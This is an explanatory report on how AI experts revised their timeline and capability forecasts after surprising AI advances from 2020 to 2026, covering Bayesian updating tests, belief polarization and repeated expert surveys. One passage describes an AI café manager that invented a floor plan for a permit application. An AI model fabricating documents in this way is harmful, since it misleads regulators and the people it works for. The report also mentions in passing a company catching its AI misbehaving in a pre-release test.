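# How AI experts revised their beliefs after surprising capability jumps

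## The capability jumps of 2020 to 2026

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) often forecast such things as when a program will win a mathematics competition, when software will do most office work, and how much danger the technology will bring. Between 2020 and 2026, AI systems repeatedly reached results years or even decades before most specialists had expected them. A capability jump is a result well beyond what most informed people had forecast for its date. After each jump, the people who had forecast otherwise had to decide how far to update, that is, to change their stated beliefs or probabilities in response to the evidence.

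Many of the beliefs this report covers are timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a particular level of ability. The level people name most often is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level ability across most mental work. Definitions of AGI differ, so two people who give the same year may be forecasting different things.

A result can surprise people in three ways, each bearing on a different belief. It can come earlier than they predicted, which counts against their timelines. It can come from a method they thought incapable of it, which counts against their theory of how AI works, whatever dates they gave. Or it can change less in practice than they expected, which counts against their beliefs about how AI capabilities turn into products and jobs. A single result can surprise people in more than one of these ways.

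### Language models, 2020 to 2023

In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. It writes by making that prediction repeatedly. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, released the year before, but was otherwise very similar. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, by Tom Brown and colleagues, reported that GPT-3 could translate sentences, unscramble words and do arithmetic with no further training when a question was preceded by a handful of worked examples. It got about 80% of three-digit additions right, while a version with 13 billion parameters got fewer than 10%. The method was surprising mainly because systems had usually been trained on thousands of labelled examples of each task, and next-word prediction had seemed to be a way to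 produce fluent prose.

The next jump came on MATH, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems) that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021. It holds 12,500 problems from school competitions, and the best model they tried solved about 7%. They judged that it would be impractical to reach high scores just by making models larger. In June 2022 Google's Minerva solved 50%. Forecasters commissioned by the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt in 2021 had expected about 13% by then. To build Minerva, Google took an existing language model and trained it further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. For each problem, the model wrote many step-by-step solutions and submitted the most common answer.

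ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, was a jump in use far more than in ability. The model behind it was a modest revision of ones that developers could already pay to use. OpenAI had adapted it to conversation by training it on people's ratings of its answers. The number of users was unexpected, reaching 100 million within about two months by a common estimate.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and reported that it scored in the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, the American licensing test for lawyers. The model behind the first ChatGPT had scored in the bottom tenth. Eric Martínez re-examined the claim in 2024 and put GPT-4 below the 69th percentile, because the original comparison group included many people who had already failed the exam. His lower estimate still left a wide gap between the two models.

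### Reasoning models and the olympiad, 2024 to 2025

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to work through long chains of intermediate steps before it answers. In this training, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, and whatever led to correct answers is strengthened. A reasoning model can also use more computing power on a hard question by writing a longer chain, and its scores rise when it does. On the AIME, a mathematics exam used in selecting the American olympiad team, o1 solved 74% of the problems on the first try, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general-purpose model.

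Three months later, on 20 December, OpenAI announced o3's results, including its scores on ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. The programmer François Chollet had designed the puzzles in 2019 so that memorised knowledge would be of little help. The solver has to infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. Over four years, as language models grew larger, scores had risen only from 0% for GPT-3 to 5% for GPT-4o. o3, a language model trained in a different way, scored 76% within the test's spending limit and 88% with far more computing power.

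In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, by solving five of the six problems. A year earlier, Google DeepMind had reached silver level, but people first had to translate the problems into a formal computer language, and some solutions took days. The 2025 models read the problems and wrote their proofs in English within the contest's time limit. In a large forecasting tournament in 2022, the median superforecaster, a person selected by researchers for high accuracy in earlier tournaments, had expected an AI gold medal in 2035.

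### Coding agents, late 2025

An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools, for instance by editing files, running a program and reading the error messages. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode recorded in July 2026, the podcaster Rob Wiblin said that in October 2025 most people found agents too unreliable for real work. A common view in the industry was that agents first needed a major advance, such as the ability to keep learning after release. In November, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. By December programmers were leaving it to work alone on substantial projects, and some posted whole games and apps that it had built over 10 or 20 hours from one short prompt. As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made progress on the supposed obstacles. More data and computing power had made each step less likely to go wrong, until handing over a well-specified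 task was quicker than doing it oneself.

Researchers usually measure such agents by their time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known series of these measurements. Wiblin reports that the time horizon in this series doubled about every seven months until mid-2024 and about every four months after that. By July 2026 the best models often completed tasks that take people 12 to 24 hours, and METR had too few tasks hard enough to measure them.

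These figures come from tidy tasks in software, security and machine learning, and they compare the model with a person new to the code, who may need several times as long as someone who works on it daily. The success rate used matters even more. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted only tasks that agents could do reliably, and in February 2026 it put their length at about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. METR's rule of thumb for tasks of the length where a model's success rate is 50%, as Wiblin relays it, is that the model always completes a third of them, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest.

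### Research mathematics, 2026

Olympiad problems have known solutions. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set a harder test, First Proof, with ten research-level problems from their own unpublished work. *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* (Harvey, 2026) reports that OpenAI solved five. Later results concerned questions that nobody had answered.

On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) such pairs, for some constant C. This count grows only slightly faster than n, because the exponent approaches 1 as n increases. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. The model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, with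 at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

Most specialists had believed the conjecture, so few were looking for a counterexample. The proof also used deep tools from algebraic number theory, a field with no obvious bearing on points in a plane. The model was a general-purpose reasoning model that OpenAI had not built for mathematics or aimed at this problem in particular.

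Most of the later results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. On 1 August OpenAI reported that its unreleased model Astra had solved ten more problems, each open for at least a decade, for roughly $2,000 in computing (The Next Web, *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*). Translating existing proofs into Lean also became faster. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which he expected to take years. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely on its own, finished the translation in 11 days.

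The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of which asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds that grow without bound in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that it can, for a fluid that starts at rest under a smooth external force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, that the proof took 88 hours from the first launch, and that checking it in Lean took another 17. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had already built a breakdown out of an infinite cascade of simpler flows. Their force was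 too irregular for the prize question, and the agents made it smooth.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It says that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from one well-understood family, lie on a single line. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread, so a proof would give very tight bounds on how many primes there are up to any given size. Hardly anyone was trying to prove the hypothesis in May 2026, according to Howlett's *Why no one is trying to solve math’s greatest mystery* (2026). In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed, but had produced a result on a related question as a by-product. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that week that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution.

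Three months later, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written programs had checked the proof. McBurnett (2026) points out in *After the heroes* that no human has read the whole proof.

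### High scores and modest effects

Practical results have often lagged behind benchmark scores. Wiblin cites GDPval, OpenAI's test of well-specified tasks from 44 professions, on which the best models beat experienced humans about 40% of the time in September 2025. By July 2026, graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, although those graders were AI systems.

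Around the same time, Andon Labs put an AI manager in charge of a real café in Stockholm. The AI hired two baristas and found an electricity supplier, but it also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs for a café that couldn't cook them. In two months the bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Most new cafés fail under human owners too, so one café proves little. But on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark that imitates a month of messy office work, even Fable fully completed a task only about 3% of the time.

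Wiblin's explanation is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer quickly, and running a business offers few such checks. Anyone who read GDPval as a forecast about whole jobs would have expected the café to do better. But AI did have commercial uses, since Anthropic's revenue in May 2026 was running at $47 billion a year.

### Smooth trends and sudden abilities

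Some of these jumps look much smaller on a graph, and expectations swung much more than measured capability did. The research group Epoch AI combines about 40 benchmarks into one index of capability, which Wiblin treats as the best single indicator. The index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times as fast after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. That is one change of slope in four years, and other analyses of the data show a smaller one. GPT-5, which disappointed many people in August 2025, was on the existing trend, and progress was at least as fast as ever in the months before coding agents caught on.

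Progress does sometimes jump. On Anthropic's own version of the index, its Mythos model brought six months of progress in three, and then the earlier pace seemed to return. Wiblin suggests this happened because Anthropic had trained a much larger model from scratch, sooner than past trends implied. He is tentative about this because there are only two data points.

Researchers also dispute whether individual abilities appear suddenly as models grow. Jason Wei and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected dozens of tasks on which scores stayed near chance up to some model size and then climbed steeply. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo answered in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the steepness often comes from the scoring.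 If an answer has ten symbols and counts only when all ten are right, a model that gets each symbol right with probability p, independently of the others, scores p^10. As p goes from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. If each correct symbol earns credit, the score rises steadily instead. This explains many of the published cases but is of limited help in forecasting. Someone who wants a working program needs every step to be right, so the steep curve is the one that matters to them, and predicting when it will rise requires knowing both how fast p is improving and how many steps the task has. The coding agents of late 2025 fit this pattern, if Wiblin is right that their errors per step had been falling all along.

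## How to tell whether a belief was revised well

In 2022 the median superforecaster expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, ten years later than it did. We can't tell from this error whether a forecaster who made it then revised other beliefs, such as a timeline for AGI, by a sensible amount. To judge that, we need a standard for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, and a person who revises beliefs by it is called a Bayesian.

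### The size of an update

In its odds form the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how much more probable one hypothesis is than another before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the same comparison afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the first hypothesis is true than if the second is.

Suppose that in 2022 someone gives 20% to "fast progress" in AI and 80% to "slow progress". She thinks an AI has a 40% chance of winning an olympiad gold by 2025 if progress is fast and a 5% chance if it is slow. Her prior odds on "fast" are 1 to 4 and the likelihood ratio is 40/5, or 8, so after a gold her odds should be 8 to 4, a probability of 67%. Moving to 35% would be too small a revision, and 90% would be too large. If 2025 had passed without a gold, the ratio would have been 60/95, and her probability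 of "fast" should have fallen to about 14%.

The answer is only as accurate as the likelihoods behind it. Someone who gave the gold a 20% chance under slow progress has a likelihood ratio of 2 and should end at 33%. An outsider can therefore seldom show that either person revised wrongly unless that person wrote down their likelihoods beforehand. Otherwise, they can easily decide afterwards that a gold was always quite likely under slow progress.

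Another mistake is counting the same evidence twice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold in July 2025. Treating the two results as independent would multiply the odds of "fast" by 8 twice, raising its probability to 94%. But once one laboratory had reached gold, a second was likely to do so under either hypothesis, so the second result should have changed the odds only slightly.

### Why expected revisions average zero

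Before the olympiad, the woman in the example can work out how each result would change her belief. She puts the overall chance of a gold at 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 12%. Her belief therefore has a 12% chance of rising by about 47 percentage points and an 88% chance of falling by about 6, which makes the expected change exactly zero.

This holds for any numbers and is known as the martingale property. A Bayesian's present probability equals the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst pictures a bar running from 0 to 1, with a weight at each possible future opinion. The present opinion must be at the point where the bar balances. Anyone who expects that next year they will, on average, give a higher probability to AGI by 2040 has reason to raise that probability now.

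Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all moved towards earlier dates for AGI over about five years. If revisions should average zero, a long run of them in one direction may suggest that each one was too small.

A run of revisions in the same direction may be a sign of poor revision, but it doesn't prove it. Revisions should average zero across all the futures the forecaster thought possible, but only one of those futures happens. In the example, if progress is fast, the chance of the gold is 40% rather than 12%, and the average revision is a rise of 15 points. Sensible people who began with doubts will then mostly have moved in the same direction.

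Some evidence can also justify repeated revisions in the same direction. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) describes a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe first. With three weeks left and a 50% chance of a gaffe each week, a Bayesian gives him a 12.5% chance of winning. After each week without a gaffe, she raises that probability, first to 25%, then to 50%, then to 100%. All her revisions are upward, and none is late. Similarly, a forecaster who thinks deep learning has some chance of stalling each year should, for as long as it doesn't stall, keep raising her probability that it will reach a given goal without stalling.

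Dates need extra care, because the martingale property applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2040, and not to a median arrival date. Take someone who gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived. The median arrival is in the 14th year from now. If a year passes without AGI, it is again in the 14th year from now, which is one year later on the calendar. Even counting the 5% chance that AGI comes in the first year and pulls the date forward by 13 years, the median drifts later by three or four months on average. (The mean date doesn't drift. It is 20 years away, and it moves one year later with 95% probability and 19 years earlier with 5%.)

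If a forecaster's median date for AGI moves from 2040 to 2041 over a quiet year, the forecaster may have made no mistake, because time passing without AGI can only push the median later. If the median moves earlier, something other than the passage of time must have caused the change.

### Comparing movement with uncertainty

Economists have built tests on the martingale property that don't require anyone to judge what the evidence meant. Augenblick and Rabin use two quantities. If a person's successive probabilities for some event are p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on, then:

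movement = (p₁ − p₀)² + (p₂ − p₁)² + …

uncertainty = p(1 − p)

Uncertainty is greatest at 50%, where it is 0.25, and zero when the person is sure. For a Bayesian, expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so someone who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be learning a corresponding amount. For a single step, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p₀ − 1)(p₀ − p₁). This difference averages zero because the first factor is fixed before the evidence arrives and the second averages zero by the martingale property.

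When a question resolves, uncertainty falls to zero, so the total expected movement equals the uncertainty at the start. Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin and the belief that both will be heads. That belief starts at 25%, so average movement should be 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The table adds two people who respond wrongly when the first toss is heads. Both of them, like the person who updates correctly, drop to zero when it is tails.

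| Belief after a first head | Movement if head, head | Movement if head, tail | Movement if first toss is a tail | Average movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (correct) | 0.3125 | 0.3125 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 35% (underreaction) | 0.4325 | 0.1325 | 0.0625 | 0.1725 |
| 75% (overreaction) | 0.3125 | 0.8125 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 |

The person who underreacts moves 8% too little on average, and the one who overreacts moves 67% too much. With real forecasts, the test statistic is

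Z = √n × (m − r) / s

where n is the number of belief changes, m their average movement, r the average fall in uncertainty, and s the standard deviation of the difference between the two. A value beyond about 2 in either direction would be unusual for a Bayesian.

The data must be repeated probability estimates from the same person on yes-or-no questions. Augenblick and Rabin's rule of thumb is that total movement should be at least 3. Reaching that takes, on average, 12 resolved questions that start at 50%, or 34 that start at 10%. A single question rarely provides enough evidence. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a Bayesian's movement on a question that starts at 50% and resolves exceeds 2.07 at most 5% of the time. Very small movement on one question proves nothing, because a Bayesian's beliefs can move that little too, as when a politician keeps avoiding gaffes.

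They applied the test to more than three thousand forecasters who gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their gain in certainty justified. Careless reporting also inflates movement, but it could explain the whole excess only if the errors scattered stated probabilities over a range of nearly 50 points.

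A forecaster can pass the test despite some serious faults. One who never heard of the o3 results passes, because her beliefs are those of a Bayesian with less information. The test also misses mistakes made in moving away from exactly 50%, because 2p₀ − 1 is then zero. And it can't be run on a series of AGI dates alone. The forecaster must also report the spread of her beliefs, because a ten-year shift is large for someone who was sure to within five years but small for someone whose range spanned a century.

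### Comparing errors with revisions

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, developed a test for forecasts of quantities such as inflation. They regress the forecaster's eventual error on her latest revision:

outcome − new forecast = a + β × (new forecast − old forecast) + noise

If she used her information fully, her revision shouldn't help predict her error, so β should be zero. If β is positive, upward revisions tend to be followed by outcomes higher than the new forecast, so the revisions were too small. A negative β means they were too large.

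Suppose forecasters in January expect a score of 30% on an AI benchmark in December. News in June justifies a forecast of 50%, but they raise theirs only to 40%. The revision is 10 points, and the average remaining error is also 10. On a second benchmark, bad news justifies a cut from 60% to 50%, but they cut only to 55%, so the revision and the expected error are both −5 points. Over many such cases, β would be 1. In general, forecasters who make a fraction g of the justified revision have β = (1 − g)/g, so β also measures how much they underreact. If they had instead overshot to 60% on the first benchmark, the revision would have been 30 points and the average error −10, giving a β of −1/3.

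Coibion and Gorodnichenko found, in American and international data, that slow absorption of news is widespread among professional forecasters. But if each forecaster sees a different part of the news and weighs it properly, their average forecast still lags behind what they collectively know. A positive β in a group average can therefore result from unshared information even when every forecaster reasons well.

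The regression needs data on many quantities, including at least two forecasts of each, made on different dates, and the eventual outcome. A variant tests whether one revision predicts the next, which doesn't require outcomes. Either version can mislead if one unforeseen advance raises every score in the sample. For example, if ten benchmark scores all jumped because of reasoning models, they provide closer to one independent observation than ten.

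This is a severe constraint for AI. Sarma and colleagues say the field lacks resolved forecasts against which to calibrate predictions of AGI. Forecasts of benchmark scores and contest results resolve within a year or two, so both tests can in principle be applied to them. But most of the argument is about the date of AGI, and there is no outcome yet to check those forecasts against.

### When the same evidence drives people apart

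In the simplest case, two people agree on how probable a result is under each hypothesis. They therefore agree on the likelihood ratio and should revise in the same direction, whatever they believed before. If they revise in opposite directions, at least one of them is reasoning badly.

*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that two people can rationally draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence when a third factor affects what it means. The paper's simplest example is an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob glance at the board and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith has white and Bob thinks Jones does, so without any error of reasoning, Alice concludes that Smith is the stronger player and Bob concludes that Jones is.

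They use the same idea to reinterpret a famous 1979 experiment, in which Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Afterwards, supporters believed more strongly that the death penalty deters crime, and opponents believed it less. The psychologists attributed this to biased assimilation, in which people accept a study that supports their view at face value and look for flaws in one that doesn't.

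Jern and colleagues offer an alternative with numbers. Suppose a study finds the truth 90% of the time if the expert consensus is right, but only half the time if it is wrong, because researchers lean towards what they already believe. Two conflicting studies are then more likely if the consensus is wrong (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25) than if it is right (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime and 80% sure that the experts disagree with her. She takes the conflicting studies as evidence that the experts are mistaken, so her belief rises to 88%. Bob is 80% sure that the death penalty doesn't deter crime and also 80% sure that the experts disagree with him, so his belief that it does falls from 20% to 12%.

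They claim only that the 1979 experiment can't rule out that its participants reasoned this way. When they drew the probabilities in such models at random, the two people's beliefs moved apart in roughly 5% to 12% of trials, so the effect is uncommon but not extremely rare. However, the models they built for the death penalty experiment don't explain why, in two later studies, only people with strong prior views moved apart.

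In 1991 Scott Plous had supporters and opponents of nuclear power read about a real breakdown that operators had safely contained. Supporters became more confident that nuclear power is safe, and opponents more confident that it isn't. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters thought breakdowns were inevitable and looked at whether the safeguards worked, while opponents thought a safe plant wouldn't break down at all. People could easily divide in the same way over a company that catches its AI model misbehaving in a test before release.

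Even so, people revised a belief badly if they could have predicted which way it would change. Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that the martingale property holds whatever someone's background beliefs are. A standard Bayesian may end up with very different beliefs from her neighbour's, but she can't expect in advance that her beliefs will move in a particular direction.

In the blog post on polarisation, Dorst imagines Nathan, who has no political opinions but is about to form some. Nathan gives 50% to "abortion is wrong" and 50% to "guns increase safety", and sees no link between them, so he also gives 50% to the claim that the two are either both true or both false. He knows that nearly everyone who takes up politics accepts both or rejects both. If he has at least a 40% chance of joining each camp, and each camp would make him at least 70% sure of its position on the pair, his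 expected future confidence in the combined claim is at least 56%. Either his present 50% is wrong or he won't revise as a standard Bayesian would. Dorst argues that such drift can be rational for people who are rightly unsure what the evidence supports, which goes beyond the standard model. Someone who takes a job at an AI company, or joins a circle of critics, and can already guess which way her timeline will move has the same problem as Nathan.

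According to Sarma and colleagues, views on timelines and risk often differ widely even among people who have similar training, work in the same organisation and have the same data. That alone doesn't show that any of them is irrational. It helps to know what each person thinks the third factor is, and whether they named it before or after the result came in.

### How people usually fall short

Psychologists have compared people's judgments with Bayes' rule since the 1960s, when Ward Edwards and others tested people with bags of coloured poker chips. In a typical experiment, the experimenter picks at random between a bag with 70% red chips and a bag with 70% blue chips, then draws twelve chips from it, putting each back. Eight are red and four are blue. Most people say there is about a 70% chance that this is the mostly red bag. The correct answer is 97%, because each of the four surplus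 red chips multiplies the odds by 7/3.

Edwards called this conservatism. In *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968, published online in 2013), he wrote that people change their opinions in an orderly way but by too little, needing two to five observations to move as far as one should move them. In the olympiad example, the woman who should have gone from 20% to 67% would instead reach somewhere between 27% and 41%. Her later revisions would then tend to be upward, as she gradually gave the evidence its full weight.

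Conservatism isn't universal, though, and depends on how informative the evidence is. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found less of it when each observation was less informative. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people underreacted to strong signals but overreacted to weak ones, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets.

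This may be the most useful finding for judging reactions to AI, because both kinds of signal are common there. A striking demonstration or a disappointing product launch is weak evidence about the long-run trend, while an olympiad gold years ahead of schedule is strong evidence. If people in AI behave like the subjects of these studies, they will change their views too much from month to month and too little over five years. Asking whether experts underreact or overreact in general would then be a mistake, since the same person could do both. The excess movement in geopolitical forecasters' predictions also fits this pattern, if most of the daily news they followed was weak evidence.

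Biased assimilation is a real failure even if the 1979 experiment can't establish it. It is reasonable to doubt a surprising study more than an expected one. The mistake is to rate a study as weaker because its conclusion is unwelcome and then treat that supposed weakness as another reason to reject the conclusion, which counts the prior belief twice. One way to check for this is to ask whether the same method would have seemed sound if the result had gone the other way.

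Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected forecasts from political experts for about two decades, studied how they responded when their forecasts were wrong. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, he recalls the 1980s arguments over the Soviet Union. Conservatives thought the Soviet system would perpetuate itself indefinitely, and liberals feared that Ronald Reagan was driving it back towards Stalinism. Nobody expected reforms as radical as Mikhail Gorbachev's, but afterwards nearly everyone felt they had been right in some way. Conservatives, for instance, said that American pressure had forced the change.

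In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock used Bayes' rule as the benchmark for how far experts should have revised their beliefs. He also catalogued the defences they used to avoid revising them. CXO Advisory's summary of the book lists several, including claims that the forecast was wrong only about timing, that the predicted event nearly happened, and that the forecaster had bad luck.

Excuses for a failed forecast can be true. An event with an 80% chance fails to happen one time in five, and a near miss is some evidence for the view that predicted it. Bayes' rule allows for such excuses, but a theory that fits more outcomes predicts less. If a theory of AI progress fits a gold medal in 2025 as well as one in 2035, a medal in 2025 doesn't count against it, but the theory was little help in predicting when the medal would come. And when the belief is a timeline, being wrong about the timing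 is the entire error. People also tend to use these excuses only for their failures. Someone who excuses a failed forecast by saying that progress nearly stalled in 2024 should be as willing to accept that one of their successful forecasts nearly failed.

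## Surveys of AI researchers repeated over the years

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI since 2016 with nearly identical questions but mostly different respondents. It is therefore a series of cross-sections, and its results can change because the population of researchers has changed or because their opinions have. The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 and surveys the same people repeatedly, which is the only way for a survey to show individuals changing their minds.

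### Thirteen years in fourteen months

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading machine-learning conferences. In 2016, 352 of them responded. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 responses from about 4,271 researchers, a 17% response rate. For the October 2023 survey, AI Impacts expanded its list from two conferences to six publication venues and offered each person $50. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 responses from invitations to 18,459 working addresses, a 15% response rate.

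The central question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Other respondents answered a question about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions are about what will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and exclude work for which being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the combined forecasts for the three waves, which are shown in the table.

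| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Answers on HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| Answers on FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |

Between 2016 and 2022, a period that includes GPT-3, the median date for HLMI moved one year earlier. That slightly understates the revision, because the median should move later as time passes without HLMI. The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025, which implies perhaps 6% by 2022. Since it had not arrived by then, the same beliefs would have put the median three or four years later, at about 2064 or 2065. Researchers therefore moved the date earlier by roughly four or five years in response to the developments of that period, which is still a small revision.

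A survey from late 2019, before GPT-3, suggests that the model made little difference to researchers' forecasts. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) surveyed conference authors and arrived at 2060, the same date as the survey conducted in 2022. The comparison is loose, since the 2019 survey required machines only to beat the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, an easier standard that should have produced an earlier date.

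The forecast date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 waves. In that time OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and two widely publicised open letters warned about the dangers of AI. The change is too large to be due to chance. Grace and colleagues estimated a difference of 12.5 years between the two waves on one version of the question, with a confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4.

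Three survey waves are too few to show whether the thirteen-year change in 2023 was a late reaction to GPT-3 or a prompt reaction to GPT-4. The timing looks like a delayed reaction, because part of the change should have appeared by the summer of 2022 if researchers had taken GPT-3 as strong evidence about HLMI. But they may have been right to treat GPT-3 as weak evidence, since it was unreliable at most of what it could do, and GPT-4 as strong evidence.

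### Every task or every job

The gap between forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) is larger than any change over time. The 2023 respondents put FAOL 69 years after HLMI, and the gap exceeded sixty years in the earlier waves too. This is odd because jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI) should also be able to do every job (FAOL). AI Impacts asked some people about HLMI and others about FAOL, so no one had to contradict themselves to produce the gap.

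Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts to framing, meaning that people answer differently when the same question is worded differently. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap, but they mention some differences between the questions. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an existing occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all jobs. Also, only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

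AI Impacts also asked researchers how long they had worked in their area and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. An area that had covered a fifth of the distance in five years would need twenty more at the same pace. The median projection from these answers was 19 years, much closer to the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (24 years) than to the one for full automation of labor (93 years). Most respondents also said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, so 19 years is, if anything, too long.

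Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier. The expected wait fell by just over a third in both cases, from 38 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 to 93 for FAOL. The researchers seem to have had no stable view of the dates but a fairly consistent sense that both were now closer. The FAOL figure is less reliable, since the date had moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, when few people answered the question.

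### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

AI Impacts also words each question about timing in two ways. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents estimate how many years it will take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. In the fixed-years framing, they estimate the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both framings concern the same belief, and each respondent sees only one of them throughout the survey.

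In 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned people to one of two question wordings about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The fixed-probabilities group, asked when HLMI would reach given probabilities, put a 50% chance 17 years away. The fixed-years group, asked how likely HLMI was within given numbers of years, put a 50% chance 34 years away. Because the assignment was random, the difference must come from the wording. Someone asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years may give a cautious 20% without noticing how late a 50% date that implies. Zhang and colleagues found an effect of similar size in 2019.

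The date 2047 calls for caution because changing only the question's wording shifted the answer by 17 years. This doesn't undermine the change since 2022, because AI Impacts used the same two wordings in the same proportions in both surveys. Even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years away, was sooner than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years.

### From three numbers to one date

Each respondent gives only three years, each with a probability. AI Impacts turns these into a full forecast by fitting a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves that start at zero and rise towards 100%. It then averages everyone's curves and finds the year in which the average crosses 50%. This year is the published "median", and it can differ from the date the middle respondent would give.

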